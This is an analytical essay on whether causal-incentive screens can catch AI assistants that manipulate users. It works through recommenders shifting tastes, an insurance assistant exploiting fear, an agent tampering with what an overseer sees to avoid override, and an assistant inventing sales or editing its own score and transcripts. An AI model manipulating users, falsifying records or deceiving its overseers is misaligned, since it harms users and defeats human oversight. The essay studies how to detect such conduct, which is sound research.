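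Their own experiment shows what can happen without stability. It uses a simulated recommender from an earlier study by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the recommender picks articles for a sample of users, who click with a probability that depends on their current tastes. A click makes that type of user more loyal, and so more likely to appear again. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever they see. Training runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst.

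Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, since a good service may fairly earn loyalty. In path-specific training, they computed the recommenders' scores as if tastes had followed a baseline. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, tastes still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. Tastes drift faster when users see the same subject more often, and an accurate recommender repeats subjects more often whether or not it gains from the drift.

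The simulation assumes that people come to like what they see, so it is not evidence of how fast real tastes change. But it shows that if the assumption holds, removing the incentive is not enough.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an impact incentive to cover predictable side effects like these. Let W be a variable such as the user's fear, and let π′ be a baseline policy, such as a script that only reads out quotes. The system has an impact incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π and some chosen threshold c,

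```
E[ distance( W under π, W under π′ ) ]  >  c
```

In other words, doing the job as well as possible moves the user's fear away from where the script would have left it, whether or not the fear helps. Suppose vivid stories sell insurance only because they hold the user's attention, but also happen to be frightening:

```
message → vivid detail → attention → sale → reward
          vivid detail → fear
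```

No path runs through fear to the reward, so the assistant has no control incentive over fear. The graph still allows an impact incentive, which requires only that fear and the reward both be downstream of the message.

This wider test, which would exempt only systems without a possible impact incentive, would send nearly every assistant to the judge. What an assistant writes can affect almost everything about a user's state of mind, as well as any reward that depends on how well the assistant does its job.

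The causal criterion would still exempt the flat-fee assistant that picked up its style from sales copy. If the reward doesn't depend on the messages, every policy is optimal, including the script, so the assistant has neither kind of incentive. Developers cannot easily filter manipulative writing out of the training text because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, it can be subtle. A model that learns from such text only predicts the next word of something that somebody has already written. The graph of that training contains the text, the prediction and a score, but no user, so it has no path through a user's fear that a designer could cut. To catch this case, the developer has to examine the training data as well as the reward.

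### Variables that change together

A path-specific objective relies on a prediction of what would have happened if the delicate state had not changed. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a wrong prediction can bring the manipulation back.

In one example, a mobile game earns money when players buy weapons, and an AI system chooses each new player's opponent. If a strong opponent wins with a flashy, expensive sword, the loser tends to credit the sword and buy one, although a cheap longsword is just as good. The designers therefore make the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had stayed the same. The system then predicts that the player will buy the longsword whoever the opponent was, so it gains nothing by choosing an opponent with the expensive sword.

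If the item is a flashy mace instead of a flashy sword, losing to a skilled player who uses it also teaches the loser how to fight with one. In every match the system has seen, either the player's ranking and skills both shifted towards the mace or neither did, so the data are not enough to determine which led to the purchase. The design works as intended if the system attributes the purchase to the ranking. But if it attributes the purchase to the skills, it will predict a mace sale even with the ranking held fixed, and it will keep arranging such matches.

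The insurance assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose users also learn what a flood costs from its frightening story. Users who get the bare quote stay calm and uninformed, and 20% of them buy. Users who get the story are frightened and informed, and 35% buy. The objective needs a sales rate for users who are calm and informed, but there are none in the data. If the assistant's model predicts 35% for them, the story keeps its full 15-point advantage even with fear held at its default.

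More data might include the missing combination, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that it would come from unusual people. A player who buys the mace without believing it is any more powerful may be an artist who likes how it looks, and the system would then apply what it learned from the artist to all players.

When Carey and colleagues proposed this kind of design, they warned of a related problem: the lack of an incentive over a variable means little in practice if other variables act as proxies for it. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman's post, the researchers who introduced instrumental control incentives agreed that a system may still influence the variable as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make that distinction clear. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically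 manipulating the variable.

Another commenter gave an example in which the design works. A site suggests five posts in a row, and users leave at the first one they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a panda post, but anyone who clicks on one panda post will click on all the others. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. The design calculates clicks as if opinions stayed in their original state, which gives the panda posts only 0.66, so the site shows cats. However, the commenter added that if every available post changes opinions, the site will change opinions whichever posts it shows.

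### Errors in drawing the graph

Whether a causal graph contains an incentive can depend on where its author draws the boundary of the agent. Carey describes a program that learns to estimate the reward from each action, then picks the action with the highest estimate. One graph of this program shows an agent that pursues the reward through the future state of the world. Another shows only the final step, in which the program maximises its own estimate. In the second graph the future state is a side effect, so there is no control incentive over it, even though the physical system is the same.

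An insurance company could unknowingly train its assistant to frighten users and still pass a causal screen. Suppose it trains a model on past sales to predict which messages sell, then trains the assistant on the model's scores. In the causal graph, the path from message to reward goes through the score but not through the user, so a screen that relies on the graph will clear the assistant. But if frightening messages sold well in the past, the model will score them highly, and the assistant will be rewarded for sending them.

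A screen that checks messages one at a time could also allow every step of a process that gradually makes a user reliant on an AI system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that earns more approval for the same answer once the user has come to rely on the adviser. The adviser benefits from increasing this reliance up to a level that depends on the discount factor, which is the weight of each round relative to the one before. That level is 1/3 for a discount factor of 0.6, 8/9 for 0.9, and about 0.99 for 0.99. Capping the influence of each message doesn't remove the incentive if reliance can still grow.

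Designers also have to decide which parts of a person get their own nodes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* puts preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state" because they are hard to separate. Someone who has just eaten doesn't want breakfast, but it is debatable whether their preferences have changed. A user who comes to want flood cover during a conversation may have a new belief about the local river, a new fear or a new attitude to risk. If the screen protects fear but not beliefs, its verdict depends on how the change is labelled. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI system may not divide the world into these categories, so its planning may not look like planning to influence anyone's state of mind.

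Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *Constructive Alignment*. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, they argue that preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and that people partly construct them through interaction. A path-specific objective can hold a preference at its original value only if the person already had one. Someone who has never thought about flood insurance may have had no preference about it before the conversation.

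Even a clearly defined state of mind may be hard to observe. Designers can infer it from clicks and purchases, or they can ask users, but asking may change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Carey and colleagues suggest learning a click model by showing each user only one post, so that earlier posts cannot have changed their opinions. The commenter with the panda example objected that this severely limits the useful training data.

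Choosing a baseline involves moral judgment. Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean for a recommender to be absent. Users might see random posts, the newest posts or a competitor's recommendations, or they might use no platform at all. They might also become more polarised without the system, and whether that makes polarisation acceptable is a political question. In the insurance case, the screen may wrongly clear an assistant that tells frightening stories if the baseline is a pushy human salesperson, because the assistant has little impact on fear by comparison. If the baseline is silence, the screen may wrongly block even an accurate flood warning because its impact on fear is large.

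### A score that no experiment can measure

Even if the designers have drawn the right graph and can observe everything in it, they still face the problem that a path-specific score over several steps requires a conversation to have two lengths at once, one for each branch of a fork:

```
message → length → sale
          length → fear → sale
```

To score a chatty opening, the designers need to combine two facts about the same user: how long the conversation would last with that opening, and how frightened the user would have been after a bare quote.

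A made-up example shows why experiments cannot provide this combination. Half of conversations run long with the chatty opening, and half run long with the bare quote. Users become frightened in long conversations but not in short ones, and they buy only if the conversation is long and they are frightened. The chatty opening's score is the share of users who would have a long conversation whichever opening they got.

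If the same people talk at length with either opening, the score is 50%. If the chatty opening draws in the people a bare quote would have bored and puts off everyone else, the score is 0%. Each user gets only one opening, so an experiment gives the same results in both cases. With either opening, half the conversations run long and half the users buy. Setting the length or the fear directly wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because users would respond identically in both. The problem doesn't arise over a single step, because the length has had no time to affect the fear.

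Farquhar and colleagues note that extra assumptions can determine the score. For example, assuming that the two lengths are independent would give 25% here, but with real users that assumption is a guess. If the guess is wrong, the objective still excludes the path through fear, but the assistant may end up with a worse opening than it could have had. Carey points out that a measure of impact can avoid the problem by comparing only the overall distribution of fear under two policies, because experiments can measure each distribution separately.

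### Honest influence that fails the test

Many wrongful blocks happen because a system can have a control incentive over a variable that it influences honestly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who observes an AI agent and decides whether to override it. The agent can avoid an override by behaving well and letting the person see it, or by tampering with what the person sees. Both routes pass through the person's observations, so the graphical rule for control incentives flags both. The proposed remedy is to cut the path that runs through the agent's real conduct, then check whether the agent would still benefit from controlling the observations. If it would, the person's decision no longer rests on accurate observation.

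This remedy works because honest and dishonest influence take different paths here, which true and false statements about flood cover do not.

A graph of causes and effects may also leave out consent. Carroll and colleagues mention that someone might ask a recommender to influence them to learn more mathematics. The recommender would then have an incentive to change what the person wants to do. A screen that blocks all such incentives would block this one too, even though the person asked for the influence.

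### Identical models with opposite verdicts

Two examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* show that drawing a better causal diagram cannot remove all of these errors. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows them to him, he will come to believe them and want more. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she will want the nudges, even for times when she is tired.

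The models of Bob's and Diana's cases have the same numbers. In each, the person rates inaction at 10 and influence at −100 before the change, then −100 and 100 after it. Most people would want to protect Bob, and many would let the trainer nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the structure of the model must treat the two cases alike.

One could object that the models leave out what makes the cases different, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true. The researchers accept that a complete model would include such facts, but doubt that designers could identify all of them and elicit them from people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral preferences shift over time, arguing that one has to understand the mechanism behind a shift to decide whether an AI system should follow it.

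The researchers who invented Bob and Diana also compare eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. Two more of their examples help distinguish the objectives. In one, Derek dreams of being a poet but would be unhappy as one. In the other, the readers of a news feed enjoy clickbait at first, then stop trusting the feed. The table gives the best policy under seven of the objectives for people who start with their original preferences.

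| Preferences that score the system's actions | Bob | Diana | Derek | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Shows conspiracies | Nudges | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Those the person ends up with | Shows conspiracies | Nudges | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News |
| Those the person started with | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
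| Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Those of the moment, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Those of the moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| All preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone | News |

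With the eighth objective, the designers pick one set of preferences as the correct one, so the outcome depends on what they pick.

The fourth row includes the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues. Without the system, Derek would go on dreaming of poetry, so the system serves that dream and pushes him into a life he will dislike. The system has no incentive to change what he wants, but it does so anyway, and a screen that looked only for such an incentive would wrongly clear it. The last two objectives avoid this problem, but they never let the trainer nudge Diana. In general, all eight objectives either invite unwanted influence or are so cautious that the system may be unable to do anything useful.

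These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. It is also debatable whether stopping the trainer is a wrongful block. The researchers are unsure whether the nudges are acceptable, because Diana may be right to want some peace. They are cautiously optimistic about building acceptable assistants, since people generally manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences should count.

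## Does the causal criterion leave fewer hard cases to judge?

No structural rule can tell Bob's case from Diana's. They could just be an unlucky pair of examples, but some philosophers' view of evaluative concepts implies that such pairs will keep turning up, however carefully people draw the graph. If those philosophers are right, a causal screen might spare the judge most cases but still leave nearly all the hard ones.

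### Thick concepts and shapelessness

Philosophers call "good" and "wrong" thin concepts, because calling something good or wrong evaluates it but gives almost no description of it. "Cruel", "selfish" and "tactful" are thick concepts, which combine evaluation with description. Someone who calls an act selfish is normally criticising it, but is also saying that the agent put their own interests ahead of other people's.

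Manipulation looks like a thick concept too. It covers only influence on people, and the word usually carries a criticism. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, observes that people typically understand it in a highly moralised way. But the evolutionary psychologist David Buss, for example, uses "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A developer who wants to stop bad influence and allow good influence still needs the critical sense.

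In 1981 John McDowell gave a reason to doubt that anyone can split such concepts into a plain description and an attitude. He considers a community with its own concept of some virtue, and finds it implausible that an outsider could learn from examples to apply the word correctly to new cases without trying to understand what the community admires about the virtue. If the concept were just a description with approval added, the outsider could do this by learning the description.

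Roberts (2011) spells out a possible explanation in *Shapelessness and the Thick*. The shape of a concept is whatever unites all the things that fall under it. An evaluative concept is shapeless if the only thing that unites them is evaluative, so the outsider has no matching non-evaluative pattern to find, not even an unnamed one. Roberts's main example is tact. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it may be tactful if they are about to embarrass themselves.

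Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, gives an example in which the judgment changes with each added detail. Refusing chocolate to a small child who badly wants some might be cruel, but it might be kind if the reason is to protect the child's teeth. If somebody has just hurt the child's feelings, though, it might be kinder to share the chocolate after all. Kirchin calls this "outrunning", because it seems that no description can cover all kind acts unless it already uses the idea of kindness.

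Shapelessness is compatible with the common view that two cases can differ in value only if they also differ in some other way. Something distinguishes Bob from Diana, and a designer who finds out what it is can add it to the model. The thesis implies only that such additions will never produce a rule that gets every later pair right. A causal graph describes a case in non-evaluative terms, so if the thesis is true, no causal formula could cover all manipulative cases and no others, however many nodes the graph had.

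Roberts says there is no knockdown argument for or against the thesis that evaluative concepts are shapeless. Kirchin, who is sympathetic to the thesis, concedes that the chocolate example will mainly convince people who already believe that kindness takes endlessly many forms. If there were only 20,005 ways of being kind, a patient outsider could list them all. Kirchin therefore makes a weaker claim, that an outsider might come up with a complete list but could never tell that it was complete. Even the weaker claim is a problem for someone designing a screen, because if a causal formula for manipulation exists and the designer has found it, its success on past cases still won't show that it fits the next one.

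### Ordinary causes

The appearance of shapelessness may have little to do with evaluation. *Shapelessness in Context* points out that it is also hard to say what all horses or all red things have in common without using the words "horse" or "red". The same goes for "painful", which Väyrynen does not count as evaluative, and for some biological terms. A body structure can keep its role in development when a gene is knocked out, yet lose it when a few cells are missing, so a list of genes and cells may not capture what biologists mean by the structure. Väyrynen concludes that shapelessness is not distinctive of evaluative concepts and that most of the philosophical conclusions others have drawn from it do not follow.

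The lack of a formula for manipulation is a bigger problem for the screen than for the learned judge. People and computer programs learn to recognise horses from examples, without a formula for what a horse is, and a learned judge might pick up manipulation in the same way. The screen needs a formula, so its designer faces the same problem whether the formula is missing for a deep reason or an ordinary one.

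Väyrynen also argues that many evaluative terms have a shape once the context is fixed. An old bumblebee and an old redwood are not the same age, but among redwoods "old" can mean older than a certain number of years. "Selfish" may work similarly. Once people settle how much more happiness someone must deny others than they gain themselves to count as selfish, the term has a non-evaluative threshold. Even "a good philosopher" becomes manageable, since philosophy departments make hiring decisions despite disagreement about how to weigh originality, clarity and rigour.

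An insurance company could try this for one narrow setting, such as chats with adults who have asked for a car insurance quote. It might find that its reviewers object mostly to a few patterns, such as fake deadlines, made-up accidents and repeated requests after a refusal. A screen for that setting could be much more accurate than a general one. But the reviewers would first have to agree on a standard, and Väyrynen acknowledges that people can dispute which standard suits a context. The rules also wouldn't transfer easily to other settings, because a patient may want a medication reminder program to repeat a request after they refuse.

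### Rules for part of a concept

A screen doesn't have to match the whole concept of manipulation. It can safely clear cases that meet a condition no manipulative case meets, safely block cases that meet a condition no legitimate case meets, and leave the rest undecided. The concept's shapelessness rules out a formula that fits it exactly, but may not rule out one-sided conditions like these.

The thesis leaves some room for using a causal criterion to clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reports that thick concepts are widely assumed to have some necessary conditions that are not evaluative. For example, an act can be generous only if it involves giving something of one's own, and courageous only if it involves some risk. Roberts accepts that people can often give a rough description of this kind even for a shapeless concept. But she does not think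 this is guaranteed, since someone might think of a tactful act that shows no concern for anyone's feelings.

The obvious necessary condition for manipulation is that the act influences somebody's beliefs, wishes or choices. A screen could use this condition to set aside an invented sales entry as fraud. However, almost every message an assistant sends influences the user, so the condition would clear almost none of them. A more demanding condition, such as that the system gains from the influence, would clear many more messages. But the flat-fee assistant shows that a system can manipulate someone without gaining from it.

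Blocking has a different problem. Roberts and Jonathan Dancy connect shapelessness with holism, the view that a feature which supports a verdict in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If holism is true of manipulation, any condition for blocking may have exceptions. Making people feel guilty is a standard manipulative tactic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may not be manipulative if what they want to do is seriously immoral. Misdirection is part of many games, and plays are supposed to work on the emotions. Even a rule that an insurance assistant must not invent deadlines seems to need an exception for a user who asks it to play a pushy salesman so that they can practise saying no.

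But exceptions may be rare. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness still allows for principles that hold "all else equal", and one might be that inventing a deadline to make a sale is, all else equal, manipulative. A philosopher can leave the qualification open, but a program has to do something when it detects an invented deadline. If it passes the message on so that someone can check whether all else is equal, the screen hasn't reduced the judge's work. If it blocks the message, it will sometimes spoil a practice session, though most developers would probably accept that.

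The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a similar approach to the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation, but thinks an approximate one is good enough to define a legal right against the forms that governments should regulate. Holism is therefore not a decisive objection to one-sided rules, but it does mean that developers have to check how often a rule gives the wrong result in their own setting, and check again when the setting changes.

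Felicia Ackerman raised this kind of doubt about manipulation in 1995, arguing that the term has "combinatorial vagueness". It is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, inhibiting rational deliberation and playing on non-rational impulses, but no single one is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. If Ackerman is right, a screen cannot safely block everything deceptive or clear everything that isn't. It might still safely block messages that combine several of the features, such as those that both deceive and pressure the user. Requiring a combination would make the screen more accurate, but it would also decide fewer cases. A causal graph also has no obvious way to represent some of the features, such as being unethical.

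Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation and proposes one. In this theory, seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well this metaphor fits depends on features such as whether the influence is hidden, exploits a psychological weakness, has effects the person doesn't want or departs from what people would expect in the situation. A screen could decide the cases where the metaphor clearly fits or clearly doesn't, but it would leave just as many unclear cases in between, and they would be no easier to judge.

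### A range that evaluation completes

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept McDowell's observation that nobody can apply the important thick concepts without making evaluations, but they deny that this makes the concepts impossible to analyse. On their account, a description can limit what a concept might cover, and evaluation then determines what it does cover within those limits.

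Their example is "distributively just". It means, roughly, that a distribution is good because of certain properties it has as a distribution, without specifying which ones. One person may think that just distributions are equal, and another that they reward merit, but both use the same concept. Someone who calls an act of kindness to a stranger distributively just has misused the term, because the act isn't a distribution.

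A definition of manipulation on this model might read:

```
x is manipulation if
   x is wrong, and
   x has certain properties (not specified)
      that concern how it influences a person (specified),
      and these make anything that has them wrong
```

This division of labour resembles a hybrid test, in which description excludes what is out of range and evaluation decides the rest. Dancy objected to a similar proposal by Allan Gibbard, arguing that any descriptive meaning can stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree that it can, but reply that the neutral concept will cover more than the thick concept does. A causal screen has the same limitation, because "influences a person" works as a test but covers far more than manipulation.

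The comparison also suggests that the screen may not prevent many of the judge's mistakes. Nobody who understands distributive justice would apply it to an act of kindness. Similarly, the cases that a description can exclude may be the ones a judge would have got right anyway.

The description can also contain evaluations. Hilary Putnam argued that "cruel" cannot just mean "causes deep suffering", because surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without normally being cruel. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty requires wanting the pain or being indifferent to it. Putnam also imagined someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent. This could be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To cover this case, Elstein and Hurka replace "pain" with "some evil", which is an evaluation. A causal definition of intention might help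 with the surgeon, but it won't determine what counts as an evil. Accounts of manipulation contain similar terms, such as an "unwarranted" fear.

It also matters to a developer whether Elstein and Hurka or Roberts are right about how verdicts generalise. Elstein and Hurka assume that if certain properties make one act wrong, they make every act that has them wrong. If they are right, careful verdicts on the remaining cases could gradually yield new rules for the screen, leaving fewer cases to judge each year. If Roberts is right, the same properties may count differently in the next case, and the new rules will keep needing exceptions. A developer could test this by deriving rules from one year's verdicts and checking how well they predict the next year's. The result would show whether the screen was taking over any of the hard cases, though it wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute.

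### One graph, two verdicts

Suppose a patient wants to skip a scan. The doctor says, truthfully, that one in five growths like the patient's becomes cancerous, and describes what the cancer does. Now suppose a seller who wants a homeowner to buy extra fire insurance tells a true story about a family that lost everything because of a faulty toaster. The homeowner knows that such fires are extremely rare, but can't stop thinking about the family. The clinic earns a fee for each scan, and the seller earns a commission.

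```
true message → fear → acceptance → payment
```

Suppose each message also raises the listener's fear from 2 to 8 on a ten-point scale, which raises the chance that they accept from 20% to 35%. Both speakers then have an instrumental control incentive over fear, and a path-specific objective that holds fear at its default would give neither of them credit for raising it. If both want the payment, both intend the listener to accept. Neither has caused a false belief, so neither is deceptive under the causal definition. Yet most people would approve of the doctor's warning, and many would call the seller's pitch manipulative, because the patient has good reason to be afraid and the homeowner does not.

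A designer could object that the graph is too simple. The doctor would not have given the warning if the patient's tests had been clear, whereas the seller tells everyone about the toaster. The designer could therefore add an arrow from the listener's actual risk to the message, which only the doctor's graph would have:

```
actual risk → message → fear → acceptance → payment
```

This separates the two cases without any evaluative terms. But a public health campaign may show the same frightening pictures to every smoker, however much each one smokes, and many people would find that acceptable. A more calculating seller could look up which houses really are at risk, then terrify their owners far beyond what the risk justifies. The new arrow groups the campaign with the toaster story and this seller with the doctor. The designer has fixed one pair of cases and now has two other pairs to deal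 with, much as Kirchin's chocolate example would suggest.

Teaching and propaganda are also hard to tell apart on a graph:

```
choice of examples → beliefs → attitudes → votes
```

A history teacher picks vivid, accurate accounts of life under a dictatorship because they want their pupils to value free elections. A propagandist does the same with crimes by immigrants because they want their audience to fear immigrants. Both leave things out, sincerely believe their conclusion and don't announce their aim.

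Some propaganda has a distinctive causal structure. A government that jams foreign broadcasts cuts an arrow from other sources to its citizens' beliefs, and a screen could check for that. But a propagandist who only selects examples leaves every such arrow in place. The teacher's case is also open to dispute. A parent with different politics may call the lesson propaganda while agreeing with the school about which examples the teacher used, why, and what effect they had, so adding detail to the graph won't settle their disagreement.

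### Judgment hidden in the labels

One tempting solution is to add nodes that capture what was missing. The doctor persuades the patient through relevant evidence and the seller doesn't, so the designer allows one path and blocks the other:

```
message → relevant evidence → choice     (allowed)
message → irrelevant fear   → choice     (blocked)
```

The screen will now give the right verdicts, as long as someone specifies which messages contain relevant evidence. The story about the toaster is true and concerns fires, so anyone who decides that it is irrelevant, or that it deserves less attention than the homeowner gave it, is already making most of the judgment that the screen was supposed to replace. Kirchin suggests that relevance may itself be an evaluative concept, though he describes this as one of his most radical proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar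 problem with defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If reason includes appropriate emotions, someone still has to decide which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

"Would endorse" still requires judgment, although it looks more promising because it seems to be a plain prediction about what the person would say. If a designer allows an influence whenever the person would endorse it on reflection, asking Bob and Diana doesn't separate their cases, because both would reject the influence beforehand and endorse it afterwards. The designer therefore has to decide how informed, calm and independent a person must be for their endorsement to count. If the person must be free of manipulation, the definition is circular.

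A practical check for hidden judgment, based on McDowell's outsider, is to ask whether someone with no idea of what is wrong with manipulation could fill in the node correctly. That person could check whether a deadline appears in the company's records, or whether the stated chance of a flood matches the official figure, but could not reliably fill in "relevant evidence" or "excessive fear". It is also a good sign if two reviewers who disagree about whether a message is manipulative still agree on the node's value.

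Evaluative labels can still be useful. A company might decide in advance that a fear counts as excessive if the user overestimates the risk by more than a factor of three. Everyone could see and criticise the threshold, and it would be the same for every user. But overestimating a risk is only a proxy for excessive fear. The homeowner who knows the odds and panics anyway doesn't overestimate the risk, so the seller would pass the screen.

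Using a language model to read each message and fill in the node creates a further danger. The model is then acting as a judge, with a judge's usual difficulties, but its mistakes look like the output of a causal rule. The official judge never sees the messages the model mislabels, because the screen has already allowed or blocked them. The company might report that the screen decides 90% of cases, even though people or models are making as many difficult judgments as before.

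### Many cases or hard cases

An invented example shows how a screen can take over most of the cases without taking over much of the difficulty. Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 messages, of which 500 are manipulative. The screen sorts them as follows:

| | Manipulative | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the screen | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| Cleared by the screen | 50 | 6,650 | 6,700 |
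| Passed to the judge | 250 | 2,755 | 3,005 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The screen decides 6,995 of the 10,000 cases, or about 70%, but that share may overstate how much it helps, because those cases are also fairly easy for the judge. Suppose that the judge reviewed all 10,000 messages without a screen. Among the messages that the screen can't decide, the judge misses 30% of the manipulative ones and wrongly blocks 15% of the legitimate ones.

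| | Cases | False clearances | Wrongful blocks | All errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the screen would decide | 6,995 | 0 | 62 | 62 | 0.9% |
| Cases the screen would pass on | 3,005 | 75 | 413 | 488 | 16.2% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 75 | 475 | 550 | 5.5% |

The screen decides 70% of the cases, but this removes at most 62 of the judge's 550 errors, about 11%. The other 488 are in the cases the judge still has to review. The screen removes no false clearances, because the judge alone would have caught every manipulative message that the screen decides. The screen also makes 145 errors of its own, so the two together make 633.

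The share of the judge's errors that fall in the cases the screen decides is a better measure of narrowing than the share of cases it decides. If the judge's errors were spread evenly, a screen that decided 70% of cases would also cover 70% of the errors. It would cover a smaller share of the errors if it mostly decided cases the judge already gets right. This seems likely for manipulation, because a message that a simple rule can classify will often be easy for a reader to classify too. The doctor and the toaster seller would both be among the remaining cases.

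A developer can estimate this measure only by having the judge review some of the cases the screen has already decided, without telling the judge the screen's decisions. The developer would then compare the judge's verdicts with more careful ones, perhaps from a panel. In the example, the judge would get about 9 cases wrong in a random sample of 1,000 decided cases and about 162 wrong in a random sample of 1,000 remaining cases. If the developer reviewed only the remaining cases, they would learn how often the judge was wrong there but not whether the screen had prevented any errors.

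Removing easy cases can still help indirectly. A judge with the same number of hours for 3,005 messages as for 10,000 can spend more than three times as long on each. That should reduce errors from haste or boredom. It will do less for the history lesson, where the teacher and the parent have already considered the facts carefully and still disagree.

### Where the narrowing is real

A screen can replace judgment in difficult cases when the wrong has a clear causal description but is hard to see in a conversation. Interference with records is the best example in the insurance case. Suppose the assistant enters a sale that never happened and writes the customer a polite confirmation. A judge who reads only the conversation may find nothing wrong. A program can detect that no click came before the sale by comparing the sales record with a separate log of customers' clicks, a rule that McDowell's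 outsider could also apply.

Suppose we add another 100 cases of this kind to the 10,000 messages, and the judge would let 90 of them through. If the screen catches all 100, it decides 7,095 of the 10,100 cases, which is still about 70%. The judge alone would have made 640 errors, 152 of them in cases that the screen now decides. That is 24% of the judge's errors, up from 11%, although the screen decides about the same share of cases as before.

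The same reasoning applies to reward channels. If an assistant can change its own score, edit the transcript before the judge reads it, or delete a customer's complaint, a judge who relies on those records may be unable to tell. The developer can trace which processes can write to each record, block the assistant's access, and keep a copy it cannot reach. These measures protect the evidence the judge uses in every other case.

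Even here there are exceptions, such as when a user asks the assistant to correct a wrong entry. A designer can often describe these exceptions without evaluative terms, for instance by allowing a correction if the user has confirmed it on a separate page that the assistant cannot alter. This rule checks only that the user clicked to confirm, so the judge must still decide cases where the assistant frightened the user into clicking.

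## How reliably can people and models judge the remaining cases?

To decide whether an assistant frightened a user into clicking, a judge needs a definition of manipulation and a way to apply it to a conversation. A developer usually starts by writing instructions with a definition and examples. Several people then label the same conversations independently, and the developer rewrites the instructions where their labels conflict.

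These people can then serve as the judge, but paying them to read every conversation is expensive. The developer can instead prompt a language model with the instructions and a few labelled examples, or train a model on a larger set of labels. Either way, the developer should test the model on human-labelled conversations that were not in its prompt or training data.

Instructions rarely remove the need for moral judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false promises. Its definition of an appeal to fear mentions "excessive" negative emotions, and that of scapegoating requires someone to lay blame "unfairly". Its definition of false urgency covers pressing a person to decide by emphasising a limited timeframe, and does not explicitly require the deadline to be invented.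 If an insurance assistant accurately reminds a user that a quote expires tonight, a reviewer still has to decide whether that counts.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two reviewers give the same label. It can be misleading when manipulation is rare, because two reviewers who call nearly everything legitimate will agree on most cases by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

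```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

The disagreement expected by chance is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two reviewers label 100 messages. They agree that 10 are manipulative and 70 are legitimate, and disagree on the other 20. Of their 200 labels, 40 are "manipulative", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 32% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.32, or about 0.38. If they had instead agreed that 40 were manipulative and 40 were legitimate, they would still have agreed on 80% of messages, but alpha would be about 0.60.

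For ratings on a scale, alpha can treat a small gap between two ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.8. A high alpha doesn't show that the labels are correct, since two reviewers who both believe an invented deadline can agree on the wrong label.

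### Seventeen conversations

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In most conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Two trained annotators then rated a small sample of the conversations.

| What the annotators rated | Sample | Same rating | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
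| Tactic used in a single turn | 98 turns | 55.1% | 0.47 |
| Personalisation, from 1 to 5 | 17 conversations | 35.3% | 0.46 |
| Pursuit of a hidden aim, from 1 to 5 | 17 conversations | 76.5% | 0.80 |
| Manipulation, from 1 to 5 | 17 conversations | 35.3% | 0.61 |

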